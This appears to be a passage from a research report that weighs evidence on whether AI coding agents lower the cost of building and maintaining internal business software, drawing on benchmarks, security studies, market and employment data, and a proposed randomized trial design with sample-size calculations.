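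No agent completed a whole program without a failure. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test on 14.8 per cent of the steps and the core tests on 67 per cent. Passing every test is hard because tests from earlier steps still count, so one early mistake can make all the later steps fail. In about three quarters of the runs, the code became more repetitive and more of its logic ended up in a few oversized functions. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects built by people, the agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy and had twice the share of its complexity in such functions. Telling agents to write tidy code improved the first version, but the code then got worse at the same rate.

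The average AI charge per step rose 2.2 times from the first step to the last. This is the closest thing here to a direct measure of rising maintenance costs, but the amounts are small, with GPT-5.5 averaging $1.51 a step. Later steps also involve bigger programs, which would cost more to change even if the code were tidy, and the benchmark doesn't measure the time a person would spend on the steps the agent got wrong. Most of the programs are command-line tools and data services, and only a few resemble software built around forms and records.

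### Back ends that work but aren't secure

*BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing the back ends of 28 small applications in each of 14 combinations of language and framework, for a total of 392 tasks. It first runs ordinary tests to check whether the program works, then runs real attacks against the running program.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites published benchmark scores, read on 4 October 2026, for Claude Opus 4.5. The model wrote a working back end in 86 per cent of tasks, and one that also withstood the benchmark's attacks in 56 per cent. About a third of its working back ends therefore had a hole that the benchmark could exploit. A reminder to follow good security practice raised the share of tasks with a working, secure back end from 56 to 66 per cent. Naming the exact weaknesses to avoid raised it to 69 per cent, but fewer back ends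 worked.

These scores are probably too generous. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used AI to write new attacks for the original 28 applications, and these flagged more than twice as many solutions as insecure. It also added 40 new applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a working and secure back end for 60 per cent of the original tasks but only 36 per cent of the new ones, and 25 per cent of the hardest. The hardest had about five operations each, roughly what a single table needs to let people list, view, add, change and delete records.

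Farinha also tested whether a written list of security requirements helps. With the list, the share of working back ends that withstood the attacks rose from 65 to 86 per cent, across 28 tasks given to Claude Opus 4.5. But fewer back ends worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Part of the drop in working back ends came from the benchmark, because the stricter code rejected, for example, the test's five-character password. Farinha wrote the security manual behind the list, and 28 tasks is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that models can write more secure code than they do unprompted.

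In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and admin controls, and ran 33 attacks on each result. They conclude that the scores depended mostly on the framework. This favours Django and Rails for a purchase tool if the agent uses their built-in protections, though the Rails benchmark gives some reason to doubt that it will.

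Two security companies also report low scores, and both have an interest in doing so. On real-world tasks in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the best agent in April 2026 produced working code 84.9 per cent of the time and secure code 24 per cent of the time. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports an average security pass rate of 56 per cent across more than 100 models and 68 per cent for the best one. The tests differ too much to combine their rates.

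### Applications that exposed their users' data

In March 2025, the developer Matt Palmer and a colleague found that many applications built with Lovable let outsiders read private data. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the applications ran mainly in the user's browser and relied on an outside service for logins and storage, so rules inside the database had to control who could see what. In many applications, those rules were missing or too loose. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236* (2025) reports more than 170 exposed applications and rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Outsiders could also add or change data in some of them, according to *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), which attributes this to a lack of secure default settings.

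Lovable disputes this. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the company says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their application. If so, a finance manager who builds a purchase tool has to check the access rules or pay somebody to do it. Pluto Security, another seller of security services, reports in *CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable and other app builders have since improved their defaults, but that wrong or incomplete access rules are still the most common flaw in its scans.

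Access rules in record-keeping software are easy to get wrong because there are so many. The purchase tool has two main tables (orders and machines), four operations and three roles, which makes 24 combinations. Many of these need conditions. Employees may read only their own orders. Managers may approve orders from their own staff, but not orders they placed themselves. Employees may correct an order before approval, but if the rule lets them edit the whole record, they can also change its status to "approved".

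The screens can hide faulty access rules. A page that lists only your own orders looks right even if a program querying the database directly could retrieve everyone's. Users complain on the first day about rules that are too strict, but ordinary use won't reveal rules that are too loose. Somebody has to log in as each role and try what that role should not be able to do, both through the screens and with requests that bypass them.

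A data leak is rare but expensive, so a small increase in its likelihood can outweigh the savings from building with an agent. Suppose a leak of staff and supplier data would cost a firm $100,000, and the tool built with an agent is 2 percentage points more likely to have one. The expected loss rises by $2,000, which offsets most of the $2,800 that the agent saved. The $100,000 and the 2 points are invented, and the loss might be close to zero for a leave calendar with no sensitive data.

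### Will this get better?

Vibe Code Bench scores show that newer models write much better first versions, but so far they have improved much less at maintenance and security. In the November 2026 results of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which continues the test by Orlanski and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra fully passed 16.3 per cent of the steps, against 14.8 for GPT-5.5. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's code had half GPT-5.5's share of redundant lines, though slightly more of its logic was in overgrown functions. Veracode found GPT-5.6 Sol only two points better than GPT-5.5 on security overall, despite a 15-point gain in Python. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models with these security scores, so results could already be better.

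Agents can also do the maintenance. Researchers have tested this only in part, with the repeated extensions above, the Rails feature requests and the clean-up work that Liu and colleagues counted. None of these studies followed a business application for several years. Still, agents may lower maintenance costs, because so much maintenance is new development. If 60 per cent of it is enhancements, as Wood says, and an agent saves 28 per cent on those, as it did on the purchase tool, the maintenance bill falls by about 17 per cent. The code could then cost 20 per cent more to work on before the firm was worse off. Code review might reduce this saving, since reviews took longer after firms adopted agents.

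People write bad code too, and the evidence on whether AI does worse is mixed. The agents did worse than the 473 human projects in the comparison by Orlanski and colleagues, but Cursor projects had no more warnings than others of the same size and pace. BaxBench has no scores for human programmers. Earlier experiments were divided on whether developers write more or less secure code with AI, according to He and colleagues. For a small tool, the fair comparison may be with the shared spreadsheet it replaces, where anyone who can open the file can usually read every row.

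A small tool may not need maintaining, because the firm can throw it away and have an agent build a new one. None of the studies here tested this. In the purchase-tool example, a rebuild that reuses the old specification still takes 10 hours of building, 20 of review and 20 of repair, which with AI charges comes to $5,200. A year of maintenance costs $4,000, so rebuilding every year would be more expensive. If the firm kept a good set of automatic tests and these halved the review and repair time, a rebuild would cost $3,200, which is less than a year of maintenance. But the firm would still have to move existing orders to the new version, and it would lose any exception that somebody had patched into the old code without writing it down. Somebody would also have to check the access rules from the beginning after each rebuild.

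## Prices, contracts and jobs in the software market

Buyers of business software know its price but rarely know how many hours went into it. If agents have made routine business applications much cheaper to build, competition between suppliers should in time lower prices or lead firms to order more software. Market data therefore offer a check on the trials and benchmarks, and they cover far more software. But prices respond slowly and for many reasons, so the data are better at confirming a large change from years ago than at ruling out a recent one.

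### From lower costs to lower prices

Suppose an agency charges $12,000 for the small application that cost $9,000 to deliver without an agent and $4,222 with one. If the agency keeps its price, its profit rises from $3,000 to $7,778 and the client sees no change in price. A rival that accepts the old 25 per cent margin could charge $5,629, which is 53 per cent less, but the client gets that price only by finding the rival and asking for a quote.

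The price can take years to fall even when there are many competitors. A client who signed a five-year contract in 2024 pays the 2024 rate until 2029. The agency might also keep charging $12,000 but add a reporting screen and a phone version, so the client gets more for the same money. And if cheaper tools lead to many new orders, programmers stay busy and have little reason to cut their rates.

Total spending is an especially poor guide, because it is price multiplied by quantity. If the price halves and clients order twice as many applications, spending stays the same. If they order three times as many, it rises by half.

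### Freelance platforms

Prices should adjust fastest on freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where most jobs are short. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of Bangladeshi freelancers, describes a market with far more workers than jobs. It also summarises the best-known study of demand, by Demirci and colleagues, which found that posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do fell by 21 per cent within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to more manual work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, breaks this down into falls of 30 per cent for writing, 21 per cent for software and web development, and 10 per cent for engineering. The remaining jobs tended to be more complex and better paid.

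Average pay for the remaining jobs can rise even if the price of each job stays the same. Suppose clients post five small jobs at $100 and five large ones at $1,000, an average of $550. If they start doing three of the small jobs themselves with ChatGPT, the average for the remaining seven rises to $743. It could rise even if every freelancer cut their rates a little.

*AI and Jobs* (2023), a study in that review with nearly the same title, compared web developers with translators between May 2022 and October 2023. After ChatGPT came out, the web developers completed more tasks and earned more on average. The number of filled jobs fell in markets where AI mostly replaced freelancers and rose where it mostly made them more productive. Filled jobs in game development rose by about 17 per cent. The researchers couldn't count all the web development jobs because there were more than the platform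 let them download.

These results may be compatible, since clients could be posting fewer small jobs while established developers take on more of the larger ones. Demand also seems to depend on experience. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues found that demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices in fields where AI helps the worker, such as machine learning.

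All of this happened before coding agents. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork posts from the first half of 2025 with those from the first half of 2026. Web development's share of all posts fell by 1.98 percentage points, the largest fall of any category, while mobile development's rose by 2.27 points, the largest rise. Cheaper code can't easily explain both changes, since agents write both web and mobile applications. The figures are also shares of posts, so they don't show whether the number of web jobs fell.

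Chin and colleagues also found that posts involving AI had fixed-price budgets about 52 per cent higher than other posts in the same line of work and month. These posts ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. They also bundle slightly more tasks together, so the higher budgets could reflect bigger projects. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers go well together.

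The platforms' accounts look weaker. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report in *The Customer Is the Builder* that in the latest quarter available in October, Fiverr had 21.9 per cent fewer active buyers and 15.5 per cent less marketplace revenue than a year earlier. Upwork had 4.1 per cent fewer clients, and the value of work on the site fell by 3.6 per cent. Spending per buyer rose at Fiverr and was about flat at Upwork, which again suggests that the small buyers left first. But both sites also sell logos, videos and translations, and no study cited here tracks what clients paid for comparable database applications before and after AI.

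### Outsourcing contracts

Large companies often pay Indian outsourcing firms such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and HCLTech to build and run their software. Many contracts charge for hours worked, so a tool that saves hours also cuts the supplier's revenue. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reported in August that clients were demanding steep price cuts and suppliers were increasingly tying their fees to results instead of hours.

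Executives have given some figures for this, although the most detailed account is second-hand, from the investment firm Wright Research. HCLTech's chief executive, C Vijayakumar, said that teams need roughly 25 to 30 per cent more effort to earn the same revenue as before. If "effort" means work delivered, the price of a given amount of work has fallen by 20 to 23 per cent. K Krithivasan, who runs TCS, said that when clients sign, they typically get 10 to 15 per cent of the savings from higher productivity, and that TCS usually makes up for this by winning extra work in the same talks. The client then pays about the same for more work. Infosys tracks the effect internally but doesn't publish it.

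The effect on revenue is smaller. The bank Nomura expects AI-led price cuts to reduce the Indian firms' revenue by 3 to 4 per cent in the year to March 2027 and then perhaps to ease, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Long contracts could explain the difference. If contracts last five years and a fifth come up for renewal each year, renewing them at 15 to 20 per cent less would reduce revenue by 3 to 4 per cent in the first year. The cuts would continue until every contract had come up for renewal.

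Suppliers' profit margins have not jumped, which suggests that they are not keeping most of a large saving. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that in the quarter to September 2026, TCS's operating margin was 24 per cent, the same as in the previous quarter, and Infosys's stayed at 21 per cent. If TCS's costs had halved while its prices fell by only 4 per cent, its margin would have risen to about 60 per cent. So costs have not halved across the whole business, unless suppliers have passed nearly all of the saving on to clients as extra work. The business includes a lot besides new applications, such as running old systems, where agents may help less.

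Demand also offsets some of the price cuts. HFS Research, an outsourcing analyst firm, found that average revenue growth at seven large suppliers rose to 5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, from 2.6 per cent a year earlier. But it also reported that in the following quarter TCS signed contracts worth $9.5 billion while its revenue grew by 0.4 per cent. It attributed the gap to new AI work replacing older work that was shrinking faster.

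Small projects are the closest thing in this market to a purchase tool, and they have become scarcer. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) attributes this to both AI-led pricing pressure and weaker optional spending by clients. Clients may be building these tools themselves or putting them off. The stockbroker Kotak, cited in ANI's *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026), expects medium-sized suppliers to grow faster than the largest ones, which bear most of the price pressure. This would fit with smaller rivals undercutting the largest suppliers, though Kotak also cites weak demand.

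### How official statistics treat productivity

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates its price index for custom software without using any prices of custom software. According to its handbook chapter *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), it combines the price of packaged software with the cost of inputs, chiefly programmers' wages, adjusted for productivity. The adjustment relies mainly on an index of multifactor productivity, which measures the growth in output that extra labour, equipment and materials don't explain.

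As a simplified example, suppose the two parts of the index have equal weight, packaged prices don't change, wages and other input costs rise by 4 per cent, and the productivity adjustment subtracts 1 percentage point. The index rises by 1.5 per cent. If agents halved the hours needed to build a purchase tool that year, the index would still rise by 1.5 per cent unless the productivity adjustment changed. The adjustment covers much more than database applications, so it would reflect only a small part of the saving.

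According to BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, the published index fell 1.6 per cent, from 90.1 in 2021 to 88.6 in 2024 (2017 = 100). That whole period came before coding agents.

The official method probably missed large falls in software prices even before LLMs. *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* (Fleming, 2024), a BEA-funded study, estimated the price of software from everything that firms' IT departments use, including cloud computing and free open-source code. It fell by 6.4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2021, compared with 2.0 per cent in the published figures. Over six years, that is a fall of about a third instead of a ninth. Some of the difference comes from cheaper computing, not just from programmers' productivity.

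AI could also make the measured price of packaged software fall more slowly. When a new version has major new features, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks the seller what they cost to develop and treats that cost per copy sold as the value of the improvement. If a seller keeps its price at $100 and adds features that cost $10 a copy to develop, the index records a price cut of about 10 per cent. If agents halve the development cost, the index records a cut of only about 5 per cent for the same features, although buyers get the same improvement.

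Statistics offices in some other countries ask suppliers what they charge. The Dutch office's *Services producer price index (SPPI)* shows computer consultancy prices rising by 4.8 per cent in 2023. It has no figure for programming that year, and consultancy includes a lot of work that isn't coding.

### The 2026 fall in software shares

On 2 February 2026, Anthropic announced a plug-in for its Claude Cowork software that helped with legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. Within 24 hours, technology shares had lost $285 billion in value (Kahn 2026, *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*). Companies that sell software by subscription (software as a service, or SaaS) were among the hardest hit, and people began to call the episode the "SaaSpocalypse". According to Struta (2026), an S&P index of software companies was down more than 20 per cent for the year by 6 February, while the wider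 S&P 500 was flat.

Share prices kept falling well after February. By 22 June, shares in Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records, were down about 43 per cent for the year, according to StockStory's *Workday, Procore Technologies, and Twilio Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026). The consultancy Accenture had lost nearly 20 per cent in one day the week before, after it cut its growth forecast and said AI was reducing demand for traditional IT services. ServiceNow, which sells software for handling requests inside companies, fell nearly 43 per cent between January and 22 November, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026).

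Share prices can fall this much without any customers leaving. In a standard valuation formula, a share is worth next year's payout divided by r − g, where r is the return investors want and g is the long-run growth they expect. If r is 9 per cent, cutting g from 6 to 4 per cent lowers the price by 40 per cent. Investors also had worries besides customers building their own software. For example, if AI lets a firm employ fewer people, the firm needs fewer subscriptions even if it builds no software itself.

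The companies' results don't seem to show them losing customers. Salesforce's revenue in the quarter it reported on 2 December was 13 per cent higher than a year earlier, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said customers were signing longer contracts. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that the shares still fell more than 10 per cent because the company forecast growth of 8 to 10 per cent for the next quarter. Some of the growth came from companies Salesforce had recently bought. Longer contracts would also delay when customers could leave. Workday, whose software keeps staff and financial records, beat forecasts in November, but its shares fell 7 per cent, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Workday's AI Sales Tripled and Workday Stock Still Fell 7%*.

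### Who has stopped buying

Malo and colleagues set out when a customer should build. Over the period the customer cares about, building makes sense if

build + check + move data + host + maintain + expected cost of failure < subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

They adjust this for things that are hard to price, such as trust and convenience. In the purchase-tool example, the subscription costs $2,000 to set up and $360 per user over three years. Building with a framework costs $23,800 over the same period, which is cheaper than subscribing for firms with more than about 60 users. Building with an agent costs $21,000, which lowers the break-even point to about 53 users. On these invented figures, agents change the decision only for firms with 53 to 60 users. A larger saving on maintenance would change it for many more firms.

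The strongest evidence that firms have acted, rather than only made plans, comes from a McKinsey survey in May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Malo and colleagues report that 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had chosen not to buy some software or an extra feature because its own staff could build what they needed with coding agents. But a firm that turned down one add-on counts the same as a firm that dropped ten subscriptions, and nobody checked whether the replacements worked or lasted.

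In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 63 per cent of the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house make internal tools for their team, but only 18.6 per cent said they were replacing paid vendors. Many of the internal tools may therefore be ones nobody would have paid for.

The clearest named case is Klarna, a payments company that replaced Salesforce and Workday with its own systems, according to Dubach's blog post *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*. The post doesn't give the cost of the new systems, and Klarna has far more engineers than a typical firm that needs a purchasing tool. Dubach also cites an estimate that price rises on existing software account for about 9 percentage points of the 14.7 per cent growth in software spending that Gartner forecast for 2026. If that is right, sellers could still charge existing customers more, although the threat that customers would build their own software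 may have kept some increases smaller.

US national accounts show no general shift from buying software to building it in-house. Malo and colleagues calculate that in-house software fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent of software investment between 2022 and 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent. The remainder, custom software from outside suppliers, therefore fell from 39.7 to 37.1 per cent.

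But these figures would miss much of the change. The BEA values in-house software by what it costs to make, mostly developers' pay, so recorded investment doesn't rise if the same developers build twice as many tools, and it falls if half as many developers build the same tools. A purchase tool that a finance manager makes in Lovable probably isn't in the figures.

Free alternatives to commercial products are also multiplying. Malo and colleagues found 575 possible open-source substitutes for twelve products, a count they describe as an upper limit. A third of the substitutes date from after February 2025. In one project, AI agents and volunteers took 12 days to write twelve applications meant to rival programs such as Photoshop and Excel. In the project's own plans, the median application is rated 50 per cent ready for real work. Meanwhile, installations of the commercial products that Malo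 and colleagues tracked mostly kept growing.

### Developer jobs

American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, only 1.7 per cent fewer than at their peak in November 2022, according to Malo and colleagues. Job advertisements for developers fell much further. An index from the recruitment site Indeed fell from 233.9 in February 2022 to 142.5 when ChatGPT came out that November, and stood at 78.3 in October 2026. More than half of the fall therefore came before ChatGPT. Since January 2025, just before the first coding agents, the index has risen by 16 per cent.

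Interest rates and changes in how the US taxes software development also affected hiring, so the fall in job advertisements doesn't measure AI's effect. Employers can post fewer advertisements without cutting staff if fewer people leave. Software publishers employ only some of the country's developers, and those who write purchasing tools for a bank or a retailer are mostly counted under other industries.

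Even perfect job figures wouldn't settle the question of cost, because the number of developers depends on both the amount of software and the hours each piece takes:

developer hours = applications built × hours per application

Suppose firms order 1,000 purchasing tools a year at 100 hours each. If agents cut that to 50 hours and firms then order 2,000, the work still takes 100,000 hours, so employment is stable although each tool takes half the labour. If firms instead order only 700 tools because their budgets are tight, and each still takes 100 hours, employment falls by 30 per cent although the tools are no cheaper to build.

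A firm can also cut developers without lowering its costs, by spending their salaries on AI or by moving the work to a cheaper country. It can lower its costs without cutting anyone if the developers move on to work it had put off. The study of firms' own records found no clear change in staff after they adopted AI, which is consistent with all of these possibilities. Routine applications are only part of what developers make, so even if agents halved the hours needed to build them, the effect on total employment could be smaller than the ordinary swings in hiring since 2022.

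## How to design a study that would answer the question

A trial could directly measure what one application costs to build, and it could be fairly small if the saving is as large as some people say. Software prices and job figures don't show this cost, and studies of developers measure too many different things to combine.

### Why the results don't add up

Wittig and Mailach reviewed 45 papers and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. Even "time to complete a task" was measured in several ways. Some researchers timed people, some asked for a percentage estimate, and others asked whether people felt faster. Readers can usually compare only the direction of such results, not their size.

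The direction of the results also depends on the method. Of the results based on developers' opinions, 71 per cent favoured AI, compared with 55 per cent of those based on objective measures. Question wording may explain part of the gap. Someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that the tool slowed them down. Few studies examined why results differ. The review found 44 factors that might matter, such as experience and task difficulty, 21 of them from a single paper, METR's first trial.

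Wittig and Mailach thought the studies were too different to combine in a statistical average. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) calculated one anyway in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, using 16 results from 14 studies. Most of the studies measured time, but some counted commits or lines of code, so the researchers put the results on one scale by dividing each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure was clearly different from zero.

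The results vary so much that the average is of little use for prediction. Given the variation that Maier and colleagues report, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3. The scale also doesn't measure money. If AI saves 20 minutes on a task, the effect is 0.5 when people's times typically vary by 40 minutes, but only 0.25 when they vary by 80.

### Measurement problems and their remedies

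A study of cost needs a unit of output that AI can't inflate. Lines of code and pull requests are unsuitable because Demirer and colleagues found that large gains in writing code turned only partly into shipped software. Accepted applications are a better unit, but they differ in size, so someone who doesn't know how each one will be built should count its function points from the request. If an agent adds a reporting screen that nobody asked for, the researchers should record it but not count it toward output.

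Equal quality is harder to ensure. Some developers in METR's second trial said they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests depending on whether they could use AI. Every application should go through the same acceptance and security tests, and the testers shouldn't know who or what built it. Hiding this completely may be impossible, because AI-built screens often look alike. The researchers can ask the testers to guess who or what built each application, and if the guesses are right much more often than expected by chance, the blinding failed.

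When agents work in parallel, it is unclear how to count hours of work. METR used a practical method in its analysis of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff. It identified the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message and counted each window only once, however many sessions were running. Suppose a programmer runs three agents for two hours each and types something in nine windows. Adding up the sessions gives six hours, but counting windows gives an hour and a half. The method misses time spent reading without typing, so a trial should also record screen activity. If a programmer works on two applications at once, the trial should divide the time between them.

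The programmers with AI should be free to work on several requests at once. The person at METR with the largest estimated time saving also ran the most agents at once, 2.3 on average.

People who refuse to work without AI are a harder problem, as METR found in its second trial. Researchers can ask programmers to sign a contract before they learn which group they are in, and pay them well enough to stay. If someone drops out anyway, a replacement can finish the application, with the cost still counted in the original group's total. Researchers also need to be able to check the computers of the group without AI for AI tools, because people cheat or forget. One participant in the recipe-site study by Borg and colleagues used AI despite being in the group without it. Programmers who have used agents for two years may also be slower without them than they were in 2021, which would make the study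 overstate AI's benefit, and there is no good remedy for this.

AI also changes which tasks people attempt. Without AI, one METR employee would have skipped about 47 per cent of the estimated work in eight pull requests. Firms should therefore submit their requests before the researchers assign groups, and state what they would otherwise have done and the most they would pay. The researchers can then distinguish savings from spending on tools that firms would not otherwise have bought.

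Finally, the models will be out of date before the results appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version while a study runs, which makes the result easier to interpret but does not keep it current. To update the result, researchers could keep the requests and tests private and repeat only the groups that use AI. Assuming, as before, 16 hours of checking and repair per application at $75 an hour, rebuilding 33 applications with a new model would cost about $40,000, nearly all of it for people's time.

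### Studies that come close

The closest existing study is *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a trial that Stanford University researchers ran in August 2026 with a large Indian IT services firm. Its registry entry describes the plan but gives no results yet. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work without AI, with a weaker AI model, or with a choice of models that included stronger ones. They expected about 5,000 to attend. Each person had two sessions of three and a half hours to add features to a document-management application whose code had never been online. Participants couldn't see the tests used to score their work.

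The trial has several features worth copying. It included 2,556 employees from areas such as sales and marketing, who typically can't program. They all got AI, and the researchers set their score without it to zero. The AI models that employees used also attempted every task alone. Participants got the requirements from a precise specification in one session and from an interview with a non-technical person in the other, which tests whether AI helps less when the programmer has to work out the rules. The firm switched off everybody's usual AI tools without warning, which made it hard for people to refuse the no-AI condition in advance.

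But the trial measures scores in a fixed time, not cost. Participants add features to an existing application, and nobody maintains the code afterward. The researchers also dropped 6 of their original 20 tasks because the strongest model solved them on its first attempt. That makes sense for a study of human skill, but in a study of routine business software it would exclude the work on which AI probably saves the most.

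*Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, an older Norwegian study by Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009), came closer to measuring delivery. The researchers asked 81 companies to bid for a web-based system to track a research department's studies. They received 35 bids and paid four of the companies to each build the system from the same 11-page specification. Each team had two developers and a project manager, and the client logged its own hours for clarifying requirements, testing and installing.

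All four systems went into use, and the researchers recorded defects for about two years. The severity-weighted totals ranged from 10 to 31, although each system had passed the client's testing, so acceptance testing can't replace tracking defects after release. Because the study covered only four companies and didn't involve AI, it is useful here as a model for the procedure, not as evidence about AI.

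### A trial with real requests

In a trial that combines these features, firms would submit requests for internal tools such as purchase approvals, leave calendars or stock lists. For each request, an analyst would interview the person who wants the tool and write tests, including tests of what each role must not be able to do. The builders would never see the tests. The interview would probably make the person's ideas clearer than usual, which would help every group and might help the agents most.

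The researchers then sort the requests by size and randomly assign those of similar size to four groups:

| Group | How it builds the tool |
|---|---|
| Programmer without AI | With any framework, such as Rails or Django, but no AI |
| Programmer with AI | With any AI tools from a fixed list |
| Non-programmer with AI | An employee of the firm uses an app builder |
| Agent with a reviewer | The agent builds alone, and a programmer checks the result and sends back faults |

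A fifth group could use low-code tools, which may be the strongest alternative for the simplest requests. The researchers should also randomly assign programmers to the groups that need them, so that the better ones don't all end up working with AI.

Comparing whole requests lets the trial include a finance manager who could not have built the tool without AI, because the manager's cost can be set against a programmer's cost for a similar tool. The trial should also count the time saved because the manager already knows things a programmer would have to ask about, such as who approves orders in August.

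Everyone logs their hours, including the people who answer questions, test and review. Chen and Stratton found that reviews became longer after firms adopted agents, so a trial that logged only the builder's hours could miss much of the cost. The researchers count AI charges at list prices, and they publish hours and rates separately so that readers can apply their own rates.

Some applications will never pass, and leaving them out would make the group with the most failures look better than it is. The trial therefore needs a limit, such as twice the expected hours, after which a professional programmer takes over and finishes the job. The full cost counts toward the original group. If a non-programmer spends 30 hours on a tool that somebody then has to rebuild, those hours add to its cost.

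Firms use the accepted tools for a year. The researchers log faults, hosting costs and the changes that firms ask for, and add a few standard changes, such as a new spending limit or a second approver. People who did not build the tool make the changes, as in the study by Borg and colleagues. But unlike in that study, the people who maintain the AI-built tools may also use AI, since a firm would do the same. The researchers repeat the security tests at the end of the year. They must also report how many tools are still in use, because abandoned tools cost nothing to maintain.

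### How many applications the trial needs

The calculation uses the natural logarithm of cost, which turns ratios into differences. Halving the cost lowers the logarithm by 0.693 whether the tool cost $2,000 or $20,000. The number of applications needed in each group is about

n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of log cost and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

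With σ = 1.0, about two thirds of applications would cost between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical amount. Then:

1. The top of the formula is 2 × 1 × 7.85 = 15.7.
2. For a halving, d = 0.693 and d² = 0.480, so n is about 33.
3. For a 20 per cent saving, d = 0.223 and d² = 0.0498, so n is about 315.

A large saving is cheaper to detect than a small one because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of d. For a halving of cost, d is about three times as large as for a 20 per cent saving, so the trial needs roughly a tenth as many applications. Suppose an application costs $9,000 to build without AI. If it costs half that in the other three groups, building 33 per group costs about $740,000 in total. If the saving is 20 per cent, building 315 per group costs about $9.6 million. Neither figure includes testing or upkeep.

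Anda and colleagues' data give a rough check on σ. The spread of the 35 bids corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log price. They also cite 80 versions of a small program, for which the spread in hours corresponds to about 0.9. These figures describe different people building the same thing. The requests in the trial would also differ, so a σ of 1.0 is reasonable, though it might be too low if their sizes vary a lot.

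| True saving | n per group, σ = 1.0 | n per group, σ = 0.6 | n per group, σ = 1.0, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 315 | 114 | 535 |
| 30% | 123 | 44 | 209 |
| 50% | 33 | 12 | 55 |
| 70% | 11 | 4 | 18 |

The last column uses a 0.5 per cent risk of a false finding, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. The smallest numbers are rough, because the formula works poorly for tiny groups. If all four groups built every request, differences between requests would not affect the comparison and the groups could be smaller, but each client would have to answer the same questions four times.

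Cui and colleagues' experiments at three companies show how hard it is to measure smaller effects. Even with 4,867 developers, they could reliably detect only gains of about 29 per cent (2.8 standard errors) or more, and they found a gain of 26 per cent. But if the hours per task had halved and output had doubled, the gain would have been nearly ten standard errors.

A trial large enough to detect a saving may be too small to show that the saving is at least half. If the true saving is 50 per cent, a trial with 33 applications per group would typically give a 95 per cent interval from about 19 to 69 per cent. A trial of that size would usually show that the saving exceeds half only if the true saving were about 75 per cent or more. Ruling out a halving is easier than proving a small saving. If the true saving is 20 per cent, 71 applications per group would usually be enough to show that it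 is less than half.

Having each programmer build several applications could raise these numbers, and so could dropout. If each programmer builds three applications, one person's speed affects all three results, so they provide less information than results from three different people. With a correlation of 0.3 between one person's results, the 33 becomes about 53. Of the 449 volunteers who signed up for the study by Borg and colleagues, 151 completed their task, though paid professionals would probably finish more often.

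The average of the logarithms describes a typical application, but a firm pays for all of them. Suppose AI halves the cost of a typical application but raises the standard deviation of log cost from 0.8 to 1.2 because a few applications go badly wrong. If log costs follow a bell curve, the average cost then falls by only about 25 per cent. The trial should report the change in both the typical cost and the average cost.

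### What each kind of evidence should show

The table sets out what to expect in three cases. In the first, AI cuts the total cost by at least half and the saving lasts. In the second, AI speeds up only the coding. In the third, AI saves a lot early on, but higher upkeep costs later cancel the saving. Timed coding tasks should give the same results in all three cases, so running more of them won't settle the question. Prices should differ between the cases, but the differences may take years to appear.

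| Evidence | Large, lasting saving | Saving confined to coding | Saving cancelled later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed coding tasks | Much less time | Much less time | Much less time |
| Agents building applications alone | Most pass every test after little repair | Most features work, but finishing takes many hours | Most pass, but each later change is harder |
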